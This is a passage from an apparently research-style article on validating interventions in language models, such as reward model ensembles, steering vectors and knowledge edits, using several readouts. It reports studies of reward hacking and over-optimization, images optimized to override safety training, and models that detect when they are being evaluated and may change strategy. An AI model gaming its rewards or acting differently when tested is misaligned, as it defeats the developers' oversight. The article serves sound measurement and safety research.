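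Ending a conversation is also an imperfect measure. Models were more likely to end ordinary conversations when the preference score was low, but Williams notes that this link was much stronger in some models than in others. The link could also come from safety training, since a model that has learned to treat certain requests as inappropriate might both end those conversations and report that they made it unhappy.

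Evidence from inside the models is incomplete. Linear probes on the activations of twelve models predicted their choices with 82.9% accuracy, close to the fitted scores' 84.6%. But Williams points out that the Center's researchers did not steer along the direction the probes found, so they don't know whether it influences the choices. In a study by Gilg and colleagues that Williams describes, steering along a preference direction changed which tasks Gemma 3 27B chose but had no effect in a larger Qwen model. Even in Gemma, removing the direction left natural choices essentially unchanged, so the direction can be only part of what determines them.

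An image optimized for one model had little or no effect on another. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* suggests that the images exploit patterns of judgment peculiar to each model. Gupta and colleagues' work points to a simpler explanation. Each model they studied uses a separately trained component to convert images into activations for the language model, and right after this step, no two models represented the same images in similar ways. In earlier studies, images optimized to override safety training also failed to transfer between models. We should therefore expect the euphoric images to fail on other models, and this failure isn't evidence against their effects in the model they were made for.

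Unlike the images, at least one of the optimized texts is something people would also find pleasant. It lists sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. The texts were produced by reinforcement learning and had to consist of ordinary words, which probably left fewer ways to raise the score without writing something people would recognize as pleasant. Soft prompts don't have to consist of words, so they are a harder test of whether several measures move together. The Center's overview reports that euphorics shifted self-reports and sentiment but doesn't give separate results for soft prompts, so the evidence that the measures moved together is strongest for images.

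## Building an objective from several readouts

In the linear model, a multi-readout objective works if its readouts all measure the behavior but have no flaw in common. The seven-step procedure below is meant to achieve that. Researchers have tested most of the steps separately, often on reward models or image classifiers, so the procedure as a whole is supported only by argument.

| Step | Main support |
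|---|---|
| 1. List readouts by what could fool them | Argument from the linear model and from psychological testing |
| 2. Measure how far they agree in the unmodified model | Argument; experiments show that agreement can fall later |
| 3. Set some aside, including one of a different kind | Argument; experiments show that similar readouts share errors |
| 4. Put the rest on a common scale and combine them | Experiments on reward models, which conflict on the best rule |
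| 5. Vary the format within each readout | Experiments on images, steering vectors and knowledge edits |
| 6. Refit learned readouts as the model changes | Experiments with harmfulness probes in two models |
| 7. Limit the change, and stop when set-aside readouts stop improving | Experiments on reward models and small simulated tasks |

### Choosing what to train on and what to set aside

The first step is to list the available readouts and what could move each one without changing the behavior. In the bridge example, a preference for the letter B would raise the quiz score. A full-sentence answer, such as "I don't know when it opened", doesn't involve choosing a letter, but a general tendency toward negative wording could raise both its probability and the quiz score. A probe doesn't depend on wording, but activations can cross its boundary without a change in the behavior. None of these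 flaws would directly affect whether the model later looks up the answer, although a model may search simply because it has a search tool. Quizzes that differ only in wording share the same flaws, so they count as one kind of readout.

Next, the developers run every readout on the unmodified model, using both questions it can answer and questions it can't. They drop any readout that gives the same result for both groups. Two readouts that agree on almost every question may be near-duplicates. The size of each readout's difference between the two groups also provides the common scale for the fourth step.

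Readouts that agree at this stage may later disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Helping or Herding?* using reward models, which are readouts of reply quality trained on human comparisons. Developers often train language models to raise a reward model's score. For each task and model size, they made 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The reward models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 replies, their top-scoring replies differed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Training a language model to raise one reward model's score made the reward models disagree even more.

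In the third step, before optimizing anything, the developers need to choose at least two readouts to keep out of the objective. They use one to decide when to stop, so it helps select the intervention and is no longer held out. They have to leave the other unused until the end.

For the bridge example, researchers could train on the quiz, the full-sentence answer and the probe, use the free-text grade to decide when to stop training, and hold out the look-up rate for testing. This division is also convenient because gradient descent can optimize answer probabilities and probe scores directly, whereas grades and look-ups require the model to write whole replies.

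The held-out readout should be a different kind of measure from the ones used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their results with a larger reward model, but it was trained on the same data as the smaller ones and might share their errors. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data, to compare the replies. They ran each comparison in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

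### Combining the readouts

Percentage points are a poor common scale because the usual gap between answerable and unanswerable questions differs between readouts. Dividing each shift by that gap makes the shifts comparable. A shift of 1 then means that the readout for an answerable question has moved to its usual value for an unanswerable one.

Combining scores from several reward models can give distorted results because the scores may not share a scale. Reward models learn only from comparisons between replies to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not affect how well they fit the data. Two reward models can therefore use different zero points, which makes it meaningless to take the lower of their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by penalizing each reward model when its scores for a pair of replies did not sum to roughly zero.

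Suppose intervention A shifts the quiz by 0.9, the full-sentence answer by 0.8 and the probe by 0.1, while intervention B shifts each by 0.5. The table compares six ways of combining these shifts.

| Rule | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.54 | 0.50 | A |
| Average minus the variance | 0.47 | 0.50 | B |
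| Worst case (lowest shift) | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |
| Quiz shift, if the other two are at least 0.4 | Ruled out | 0.50 | B |

The average is right if the readouts measure uncertainty roughly equally well and differ mainly because of independent errors, which partly cancel. If the probe's 0.1 for A is a bad measurement, A is probably the better intervention. The worst case is right if each readout can fail in its own way and the developers need all of them to move. If the probe works and a tendency toward negative wording raised A's other two scores, those gains are largely an artifact and B is better.

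Constraints suit a situation where one readout matters most and the others guard against particular failures. The developers maximize

s₁ + μ₂(s₂ − c₂) + μ₃(s₃ − c₃)

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shifts and c₂ and c₃ are the minimum acceptable values. They raise the weight μ₂ while s₂ is below c₂ and lower it toward zero once s₂ is above, and treat μ₃ the same way. The result depends heavily on the minimums, because A would win if they were 0.05 instead of 0.4. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a related method by Moskovitz and colleagues. It first finds the reward score beyond which further optimization stops helping, then trains the model to reach that score while staying close to the original model.

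Experiments have produced conflicting results on the worst-case rule, which judges a reply by the lowest score any reward model gives it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models to imitate a much larger one, which stood in for human judgment. In one version, they deliberately mislabeled 25% of the training comparisons. They had a language model write up to 12,500 replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. With mislabeled data, choosing by the average score eventually made the replies worse according to the large reward model, but choosing by the lowest score, or by the average minus half the variance, did not.

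Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the worst case worked less well than taking the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. They used human comparisons instead of labels from a larger model, which may explain why their result differs from the other study's, but neither study isolates the reason.

One known weakness of the worst-case rule is its sensitivity to noise. Suppose the developers measure the quiz and the sentence exactly, but the probe's shift has a standard error of 0.3. B's true worst case is 0.5, but its measured worst case averages only 0.38, because errors in the probe can lower the minimum but never raise it above 0.5. An intervention that shifts the first two readouts by 0.4 and the probe by 1.0 has a lower true worst case, but its measured worst case averages 0.40, so it would look better than B. The rule therefore favors interventions that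 push the noisy readout further than necessary. In gradient descent, only the lowest readout affects each update, so a noisy readout can also dominate the training.

The average has a different weakness in that it counts near-duplicate readouts twice. Suppose two quizzes have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 each with the probe. The table shows how far the best change of length 1 moves each readout in the linear model.

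| Rule | First quiz | Second quiz | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Average the quizzes, then average with the probe | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Averaging scores within each kind of readout first seems a reasonable default, because it gives almost the same result as taking the worst case and is less sensitive to noise. Taking the worst case is then most useful across kinds, once each kind has enough questions to give a stable score.

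### Varying the format

Training over varied views of the same input comes from research on adversarial images. An optimized image often stops fooling a classifier when someone photographs it from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with a method they called expectation over transformation. It maximizes

average over t of [log Pr(y | t(x′)) − λ d(t(x′), t(x))]

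Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and y is the wrong label the researchers want. Each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, and d measures how different the two images look after the transformation. The computer samples new transformations at every step, so a change that works from only one angle scores poorly.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images this way and tested each under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an optimized surface pattern, and the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The training had only approximated the real lighting and cameras used for these photographs. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports that training on a set of basic transformations also made optimized changes robust to various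 transformations not used in training.

To apply the idea to a steering vector v, developers average over questions i and formats t:

L(v) = average over i and t of [−log Pr(a_{i,t} | t(x_i), v)]

The desired answer a_{i,t} has to change with the format, so that a preference for one letter helps on some quizzes and hurts on others. Averaging over label assignments had a similar effect on the NormBank vectors.

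Varying a readout's format makes it more robust, but it is still the same readout. The classifier classified the turtle as a rifle from most angles, but people still saw a turtle.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, applied a similar idea to knowledge edits with a method called CoRE. It builds on MEMIT, which already places short texts before the prompt while optimizing a new fact. These texts start with common words like "The" and "Because" and have little to do with the fact. CoRE instead uses combinations of the subject, the old answer and the new answer. It also adds a penalty

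(λ / LD) × sum over layers ℓ and pairs i < j of |h_i^ℓ − h_j^ℓ|²

where h_i^ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ with context i, and L and D are the numbers of layers and of entries in each activation. The penalty discourages changes that depend on one particular context.

The table shows success after 1,000 edits. An edit counted as successful only if the model wrote the new answer and did not mention the old one within 50 tokens.

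| Model and method | No context | Context related to the old answer | Context containing the old answer | Paraphrased prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 90.9% | 72.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3, varied contexts | 92.7% | 80.1% | 49.8% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3, varied contexts and penalty | 92.4% | 83.1% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| Mistral, MEMIT | 86.5% | 71.0% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Mistral, varied contexts | 86.6% | 74.2% | 58.8% | 71.8% |
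| Mistral, varied contexts and penalty | 88.3% | 79.8% | 63.0% | 77.1% |

The full method gained about 9 to 13 points when a context was about the old answer, but only about 2 points without a context. These contexts test generalization better because they mention things connected with the old answer, such as a rival company, and CoRE's training contexts did not include those words. In a separate test on Llama 3, CoRE still helped when the related text came from the user instead of appearing as plain text, with 84.9% success against MEMIT's 73.9%.

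All these columns measure whether the model completes a statement with the new answer, so they show that the edit works in more contexts but not that the model can use the fact. A different editing method can also make edits more robust to context. Park, Kim and Jo, who developed the editor SUIT, tested AlphaEdit on the same six types of context and found an average success rate of 91.0%, compared with 74.5% for MEMIT. When the context contained the old answer, MEMIT scored far higher in their tests than in the CoRE experiments, so the two sets of scores are probably not comparable.

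### Refitting, limiting the change and stopping

Probes and other learned readouts need refitting because the model can change after they are fitted. Refitted probes reduced harmful behavior much more than fixed ones did. Refitting requires labels that the intervention doesn't change. For uncertainty, developers can label each question by whether the original model answered it correctly, since learning to say "I don't know" should not affect what the model knew. After each refit, they have to rescale the probe's score, or a change in its units could look like a change in the model.

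The last step limits how far the intervention moves the model. Developers can penalize the length of a steering vector, the size of a weight change or the drift in the model's next-token probabilities. Coste and colleagues tested a drift penalty while training a language model against groups of reward models. The worst-case and variance rules alone reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented over-optimization without noticeably reducing performance. With only one reward model and mislabeled data, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, which removed much of the improvement. Combining several readouts therefore allowed a much weaker limit on the change.

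In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a steering vector's strength together with its direction and added the vector only at a few tokens of the prompt. The usual approach adds the vector at every token, including those the model writes, and chooses its strength afterward by testing hundreds of steered replies. Bao and colleagues' vectors steered more effectively than vectors added at every token and struck a better balance between preserving general abilities and resisting attempts to undo the steering.

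Limits on size do not show when an objective has stopped being useful. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes indicators for stopping training before quality collapses. In the bridge example, the developers would grade free-text replies every few hundred steps and keep the last version before the grade leveled off. They should set the rule in advance and allow for noise, because picking the best of fifty noisy grades would almost certainly overstate the improvement. This rule is a simpler version of the one in Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, which needed an estimate of the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

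### Training on what follows from a fact

For a knowledge edit, some of the most useful additional readouts are questions whose answers depend on the new fact. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, trained an editor on such questions. It builds on MEND, in which a second network learns to convert the gradient from a new fact into a better weight change. MEND trains this network so that the edited model can answer paraphrases of the fact. PropMEND instead minimizes

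−(1/P) × [log Pr(a₁ | q₁) + … + log Pr(a_P | q_P)]

where q₁ to q_P are questions that follow from the fact, a₁ to a_P are their answers, and the edited model supplies the probabilities. After training, the network needs only the text of a new fact to make an edit.

Liu and colleagues tested PropMEND on RippleEdits questions whose answers do not appear in the edited fact. A small Llama model answered 9.2% correctly before editing, 12.7% after MEMIT and 22.4% after PropMEND. Putting the new fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%. Many of the questions were about obscure people and places the model may not have known, so even a perfect edit might not have reached 100%.

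A cleaner test followed, using invented people and companies linked to well-known things. For example, the new fact might be that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and the question would be which currency is used in the country where he was born. The table shows accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

| Method | Familiar entities and relations | New entities | New relations | Both new |
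|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| PropMEND, 4,000 training examples | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, 30,000 examples and a larger network | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of readout. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of PropMEND on paraphrases instead of follow-on questions, accuracy in the first column fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. But more training brought the familiar cases close to 100% without improving the cases where both were new. The network seems to have learned to spread facts along particular relations rather than to make any fact usable.

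*K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) also edits in facts that follow from the original edit. After changing the British prime minister to Rishi Sunak, it looks up related facts in a database and edits "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" to produce "Akshata Murty". In GPT-J, this raised accuracy on questions of two to four steps from 8.1% with MEMIT to 14.5%. Accuracy was still 11.5% without the links that the test questions used, so about half of the gain came from a change that carried over to other questions, and the rest from facts that the extra edits had effectively supplied.

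Adding more facts creates a new problem, because edits to closely related facts can interfere with each other and with facts that should stay the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, optimize the values for all the neighboring facts together before changing any weights. Their objective is

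L = sum over i of [−log Pr(o_i | v_i) + α(1 + d_i)|v_i − Wk_i|²] + β × sum over pairs i < j of s_ij|v_i − v_j|²

As in ROME, k_i is the key for fact i, v_i is its new value and W is the matrix that stores the facts. The first term makes each new answer o_i probable. The second limits the size of the change, more strictly when k_i resembles the key of a fact to preserve, and d_i measures that resemblance. The third keeps two values close together when their keys are close, since one matrix cannot easily return very different values for nearly identical keys.

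Huang and colleagues gave every method the same neighboring facts. The table shows their results on RippleEdits for Llama 3.

| Type of question | AlphaEdit | Best alternative | Joint optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 99.2% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Logical consequences | 60.5% | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| Other names for the subject | 62.6% | 68.5% | 73.3% |
| Other facts about the subject preserved | 55.7% | 58.7% | 72.4% |
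| Other correct answers preserved | 41.4% | 49.7% | 63.8% |

The penalties worked as Huang and colleagues intended. Without the penalty on pairs, the score for logical consequences fell to 61.2%, and without the limit on size, the score for preserving other facts about the subject fell to 56.1%. The method also cancels an edit if the optimized values still make the new answers too improbable. This check canceled only 3.7% of edits but accounted for much of the gain. Without it, the score for logical consequences was 66.4%, about 3 points above the best alternative. Huang and colleagues made the edits one after another, so a few bad ones may have damaged many others.

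It is unclear how much of the gain in logical consequences reflects generalization. The method generates neighboring facts with logical rules, and the benchmark tests similar consequences, so the generated facts may overlap with the tested ones. Holding out the tested links, as Markowitz and colleagues did, would settle this.

Another way to widen an edit is to train on the reasons for an answer. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected medical exam questions that a model answered wrongly. The target of the edit was the correct answer, a passage from a reference text, or a rationale the model wrote from that passage. They then tested whether the edited model could apply the knowledge in new clinical scenarios.

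| Method | Llama 8B: answer | Llama 8B: passage | Llama 8B: rationale | Qwen 7B: answer | Qwen 7B: passage | Qwen 7B: rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 41.6% | 46.0% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| ROME | 29.6% | 40.3% | 44.7% | 19.3% | 51.0% | 32.0% |
| MEMIT | 25.2% | 38.0% | 36.4% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 31.2% | 33.5% | 36.6% | 42.0% | 36.0% | 36.2% |

Rationales did better than bare answers in seven of the eight comparisons, but the plain passage did better than the rationale in three. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model more to learn than one short answer, just as varied documents help in synthetic document fine-tuning. The scores are best compared with the 25% or so expected from random guessing among four options, because the unedited model scored 0% only as a result of Chen and colleagues choosing scenarios it got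 wrong. MEMIT's edits with bare answers scored barely above 25%.

### Shared errors, lost checks and cost

The most serious objection to combining readouts is that they can all be wrong in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models were more robust than single ones but did not eliminate the problem. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers. The reward models all made similar errors, so none of the rules for combining their scores could detect the errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as a group grows, training against it converges to what its average score rewards, including any bias the members share.

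The usual reply is to choose readouts that differ more. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this: groups of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning. But even the models from different pretraining runs learned from the same human comparisons. A quiz, a probe and a later action plausibly share fewer errors than five reward models do, but these experiments don't test this.

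A second objection is that a readout can no longer serve as an independent check once it is part of the objective. If developers have only two kinds of readout, training on both will probably produce a better intervention, but they won't be able to tell whether it worked. Whether to train on both depends on how much harm a false success would do, so the choice isn't purely technical.

An untested improvement may be acceptable for a model that flatters users slightly less than intended. For a safety property, developers should usually keep one kind of readout out of training, even if this makes the intervention somewhat weaker. New quizzes or probes made after training mostly repeat the kinds of readout already used. PropMEND shows why a separate check matters. Without the questions about new entities and relations, an accuracy of 98.5% would have made the problem look nearly solved.

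The third objection is that groups of reward models need extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that this is true even when their members are small additions to a shared model. Coste and colleagues consider the increase modest, since developers only have to fine-tune several copies of an existing model. Groups whose members had different pretraining worked better, but they need much more computation.

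Developers can avoid some of this computation by sampling. Athalye and colleagues used 40 views of a 3D object at each step and reused up to 80% of them in the next. Developers could likewise sample a few formats per step instead of running them all. Other methods do more of the computation in advance. PropMEND added 102 seconds to a test with 50 edits, compared with 1,059 for MEMIT, but it first requires training a second network as large as the model it edits. Training on rationales uses more memory as the rationales get longer, which makes large batches of edits difficult.

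A wider objective can also weaken the effect on the original measure. Athalye and colleagues had to change an image more to cover a wider range of views. Joint optimization lost 3 points on the edited fact, and averaging over label assignments cut a steering vector's gain on the original NormBank quiz by almost three-quarters. Developers who compare interventions only on the original measure will therefore tend to choose the one optimized for a narrower objective.

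## Testing on readouts the intervention was not trained on

Developers optimize an intervention to move the trained readout, so a reviewer already knows that it moved and needs to check how far other readouts moved. If the developers set some aside before training, the reviewer can start with those. Otherwise, the reviewer has to find new ones that differ in kind from everything the developers used. To interpret a shift in a held-out readout, the reviewer also needs to know how far that readout moves after a meaningless change to the model and how far it moves when the model really is in the intended state.

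### Comparing with random changes

Any strong intervention disturbs a model, and the disturbance can look like the intended effect. In Jung and colleagues' story-writing experiment, steering along a random direction reduced the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points. Steering away from social events at the same strength reduced it by 24 points, so general disturbance could account for about a quarter of that drop.

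A single random direction isn't enough to tell whether 6.6 points is typical. Gao and colleagues used five random vectors, and the standardized effect on the original quiz was between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever one they subtracted, so five were enough in that case. Raj used 20 for each setting. A steering vector with no special effect would outperform all 20 random vectors by chance 1 time in 21, which is close to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

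Raj matched the control vectors to the real ones in three ways. Some were random vectors of the same length. Others came from the same examples and procedure as the real vector, but Raj reversed each pair of examples with probability one half, which scrambles their meaning. The rest were random vectors that Raj scaled until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. This is stricter than matching length, because even a long random vector may have little effect on the output. The average effect on answers was near zero for all three kinds of control, while the real vectors shifted answers by 12.4 points.

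Scrambling also works for other interventions. Developers can train a soft prompt or fine-tune a model on shuffled labels and leave every other setting unchanged. For a knowledge edit, they can insert an unrelated fact and check that answers about the original subject stay the same.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds a rival direction to the random ones. To show that a direction represents a concept such as Paris, steering along it must raise the probability of Paris relative to a control concept. Steering along the control concept's direction must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither. The paper also defines strength in a way that allows comparison between models:

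h′ = h + c|h|d

Here d is a direction of length 1 and |h| is the activation's length, so c = 0.1 always means a push one-tenth as long as the activation.

### Comparing with a natural case

A natural case shows how far a readout should move if the intervention succeeds. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used one in *Don't Ask* to check their probes for four states, including happiness and interest. For example, they told eight chat models to reply in the happiest way possible, then deleted the instruction and ran the probe on the reply. Scores were higher than after the opposite instruction in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the median differences for the four states ranged from 2.0 to 6.7 standard deviations.

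A model that follows such an instruction may only be playing a part, so it is better to change the question than to tell the model how to behave. In the bridge example, suppose the unmodified model usually admits that it knows nothing about bridges with invented names. The developers want it to respond the same way to real bridges whose opening dates it doesn't know. The natural gap for each readout is then the difference between invented and real bridges before any intervention, and the transfer ratio is

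ratio = (held-out shift / its natural gap) / (trained shift / its natural gap)

A ratio of 1 means the two readouts moved in their natural proportion. Dividing by the natural gap also corrects for grading errors. If a grader mislabels 20% of doubtful replies and 20% of confident ones, every measured difference between two rates shrinks to 60% of its true size. Both the shift and the gap shrink by this factor, so their ratio stays the same, provided the grader is no worse at judging steered text.

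The reviewer can calculate error bars with a bootstrap, which means drawing questions at random, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, then recalculating the whole ratio. Raj did this 10,000 times for each shift and reported the range that held the middle 95% of results. All the results for a question should be drawn together, because the same question can be easy or hard on every readout. The bootstrap doesn't account for luck in the optimization, so developers also need to build the intervention several times.

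The ratio of the shift on an untrained readout to the shift on the trained one is meaningless when the trained shift is close to zero. Raj tested sycophancy vectors from one subject area on questions from another, and therefore calculated this ratio only for the nine cases with a clear effect in the original area. In the median case, 46.5% of the effect remained.

### A worked example

The table gives invented results for a new steering vector that its developers optimized only on the quiz. They tested it on 400 real bridges and compared it with 20 random vectors of the same length. The steering vector should not change the values in the last two rows.

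| Readout | Real bridges, unmodified | Invented bridges, unmodified | Real bridges, with the vector | Real bridges, random vectors: average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: "(B) No" | 20% | 70% | 72% | 22% (15–29%) |
| Doubt in free text | 15% | 65% | 49% | 19% (14–25%) |
| New uncertainty probe | 30% | 80% | 65% | 30% (27–33%) |
| Looks up the answer | 10% | 50% | 18% | 14% (9–19%) |
| "(B) No" to "Is this about a bridge?" | 2% | 3% | 4% | 3% (1–5%) |
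| Doubt in free text on questions the model can answer | 3% | – | 6% | 4% (2–7%) |

The probe reads a later layer than the one where the developers add the vector, so its score doesn't shift automatically.

The reviewer subtracts the average for random vectors from the result with the real one, then divides by the natural gap.

| Readout | Shift beyond random | Natural gap | Scaled shift | Transfer ratio (95% range) |
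|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 50 points | 50 points | 1.00 | – |
| Free text | 30 points | 50 points | 0.60 | 0.60 (0.44–0.76) |
| Probe | 35 points | 50 points | 0.70 | 0.70 (0.52–0.88) |
| Look-ups | 4 points | 40 points | 0.10 | 0.10 (0.00–0.20) |

This vector does more than favor the letter B. The model still answers the question about the topic correctly, and it expresses little extra doubt on questions it can answer. Free-text doubt and the probe reading both changed much more than they did with any random vector. But both ratios are clearly below 1, so the change looks larger on the quiz than it is.

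For look-ups, by contrast, the rate of 18% is within the range for random vectors. Without that comparison, the ratio would have been 0.19 instead of 0.10. The readout itself works, since the unmodified model looks up half of the invented bridges.

The vector makes the model express uncertainty, but there is no good evidence that the model acts on it. That may be enough for a developer who wants honest answers, but not for one who relies on the model to check facts. Before giving up on getting the model to look things up, the developers should check when they apply the vector. If they add it only after the reply has begun, it may be too late to affect whether the model searches.

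### Convergent and discriminant validity

This way of reading the table comes from Campbell and Fiske. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, as the quiz, the free text and the probe partly do here. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other traits, which is why the table includes two rows whose values should not change.

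Campbell and Fiske asked that two methods of measuring the same trait correlate highly, and more highly than measures of different traits do, even when those measures share a method. They cite a 1936 study in which a social intelligence test failed this requirement. Three parts of the test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of a general mental test that used a similar kind of question. The results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

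For interventions, we compare how much each measure shifts instead of how measures correlate. A vector meant to create uncertainty should change how much doubt the model expresses in free text more than it changes quiz answers about something else. Campbell and Fiske considered two clearly different methods enough to show convergence. Discrimination is harder to show, because no number of comparisons can separate a trait from every other trait. For the same reason, a reviewer can't rule out every side effect of an intervention.

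Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the original guidelines rely on raw correlations, which measurement error distorts, and include no formal significance tests. They revise the guidelines by measuring each combination of trait and method with several questions, estimating the correlations without measurement error, and testing each guideline statistically.

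Researchers have also applied the method to language models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two personality questionnaires and required correlations for the same trait to exceed correlations between different traits by more than 0.40 on average. But both questionnaires ask the model to describe itself, so they could share a flaw. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared self-reports with ratings of what the models wrote. It relied mainly on human raters, because language models used as raters may share biases with the models they rate.

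### Reading disagreement

Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two methods disagree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. With an intervention, the change may also be too weak or act in the wrong place. The table applies these explanations to four common patterns.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trained readout moves | The change is specific to that readout, or the others don't respond to this behavior in this model | Check the others on the natural case, then change the trained readout's format |
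| All outputs move, but internal measures do not | The model is playing a part, the probe is outdated, or it reads the wrong layer | Refit the probe, try later layers, and ask the model to scrutinize its answers |
| Internal measures move, but behavior does not | Activations crossed the probe's boundary with no further effect, the behavior doesn't depend on this property, or the change is too weak | Fit a new probe, increase the strength, and steer the unmodified model along the new probe's direction |
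| Readouts move in opposite directions | Measuring changes the state, one readout reflects general disturbance, or the behavior has separate parts | Take internal measurements before asking anything, compare with random changes, and check each readout on the natural case |

Image generation provides an example of the first pattern. *When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward* describes taking a generator set to produce one kind of object and steering it toward a prompt that named another. Steering from a panda to a lion worked, and a held-out classifier gave "lion" a probability of 0.81. When the two objects were too dissimilar, the reward score stayed close to its normal value for a correct image, but two held-out classifiers gave the requested object a probability of only about 0.14. The same classifiers had recognized the lion, so they evidently worked.

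For the other patterns, it is especially important to know how the readouts behaved before the intervention.

### What a model represents and what it states

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether models can tell that someone is testing them. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

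The models rarely mentioned being tested. A second language model graded their replies from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of it), and at least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. Prompts that the probe scored as more test-like were not much more likely to make a model mention being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

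Yet steering toward the "evaluator" end of the same direction raised the average grade by about 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. Two readouts can therefore be almost unrelated across ordinary prompts even though intervening on one changes the other. The linear model had the opposite problem, where two readouts agreed on ordinary text but diverged under optimization.

The correlation may be low partly because all 1,000 prompts in that comparison came from one benchmark, so they were all tests, and nearly all the replies had the same grade. Campbell and Fiske warned that a narrow range of cases lowers correlations. A mixture of tests and real conversations might have produced a stronger one. The steering result also has limits. The strongest steering vectors were as long as a typical activation, and at some settings one model returned empty replies. A direction built partly from the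 word "evaluator" might also make a model talk about evaluation without making it believe that someone is testing it.

### When the question changes the answer

In Martorell and Bianchi's main experiment, readouts moved in opposite directions without any intervention. Each of their eight models, which had 1 to 27 billion weights, held 100 ten-turn conversations. After each turn, they asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9, then removed the question before continuing. Ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average over the conversation, while the probe readings for those states fell.

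One reason may be that the question disturbs what it is supposed to measure. Asking for a rating moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point before an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far, so the effect seems to come from questions in general, not just questions about feelings. Among the cases with a clear positive link, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when the researchers read it after the question and 2.0% when they read it before.

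Steering changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. For two small models, Martorell and Bianchi compared the effects with those of 20 random directions, and four of the eight effects were larger than all 20. The ratings are therefore not arbitrary, but they measure any particular state poorly. A rating was linked more strongly to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

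If an intervention raises a model's rating of its happiness, the reviewer should therefore read the probe before asking for the rating. It also helps to ask a neutral question in the same format and check whether ratings of interest and focus rise just as much. Martorell and Bianchi tested compressed models with only one wording for each state, so other questions or larger models might do better.

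### When agreement is not enough

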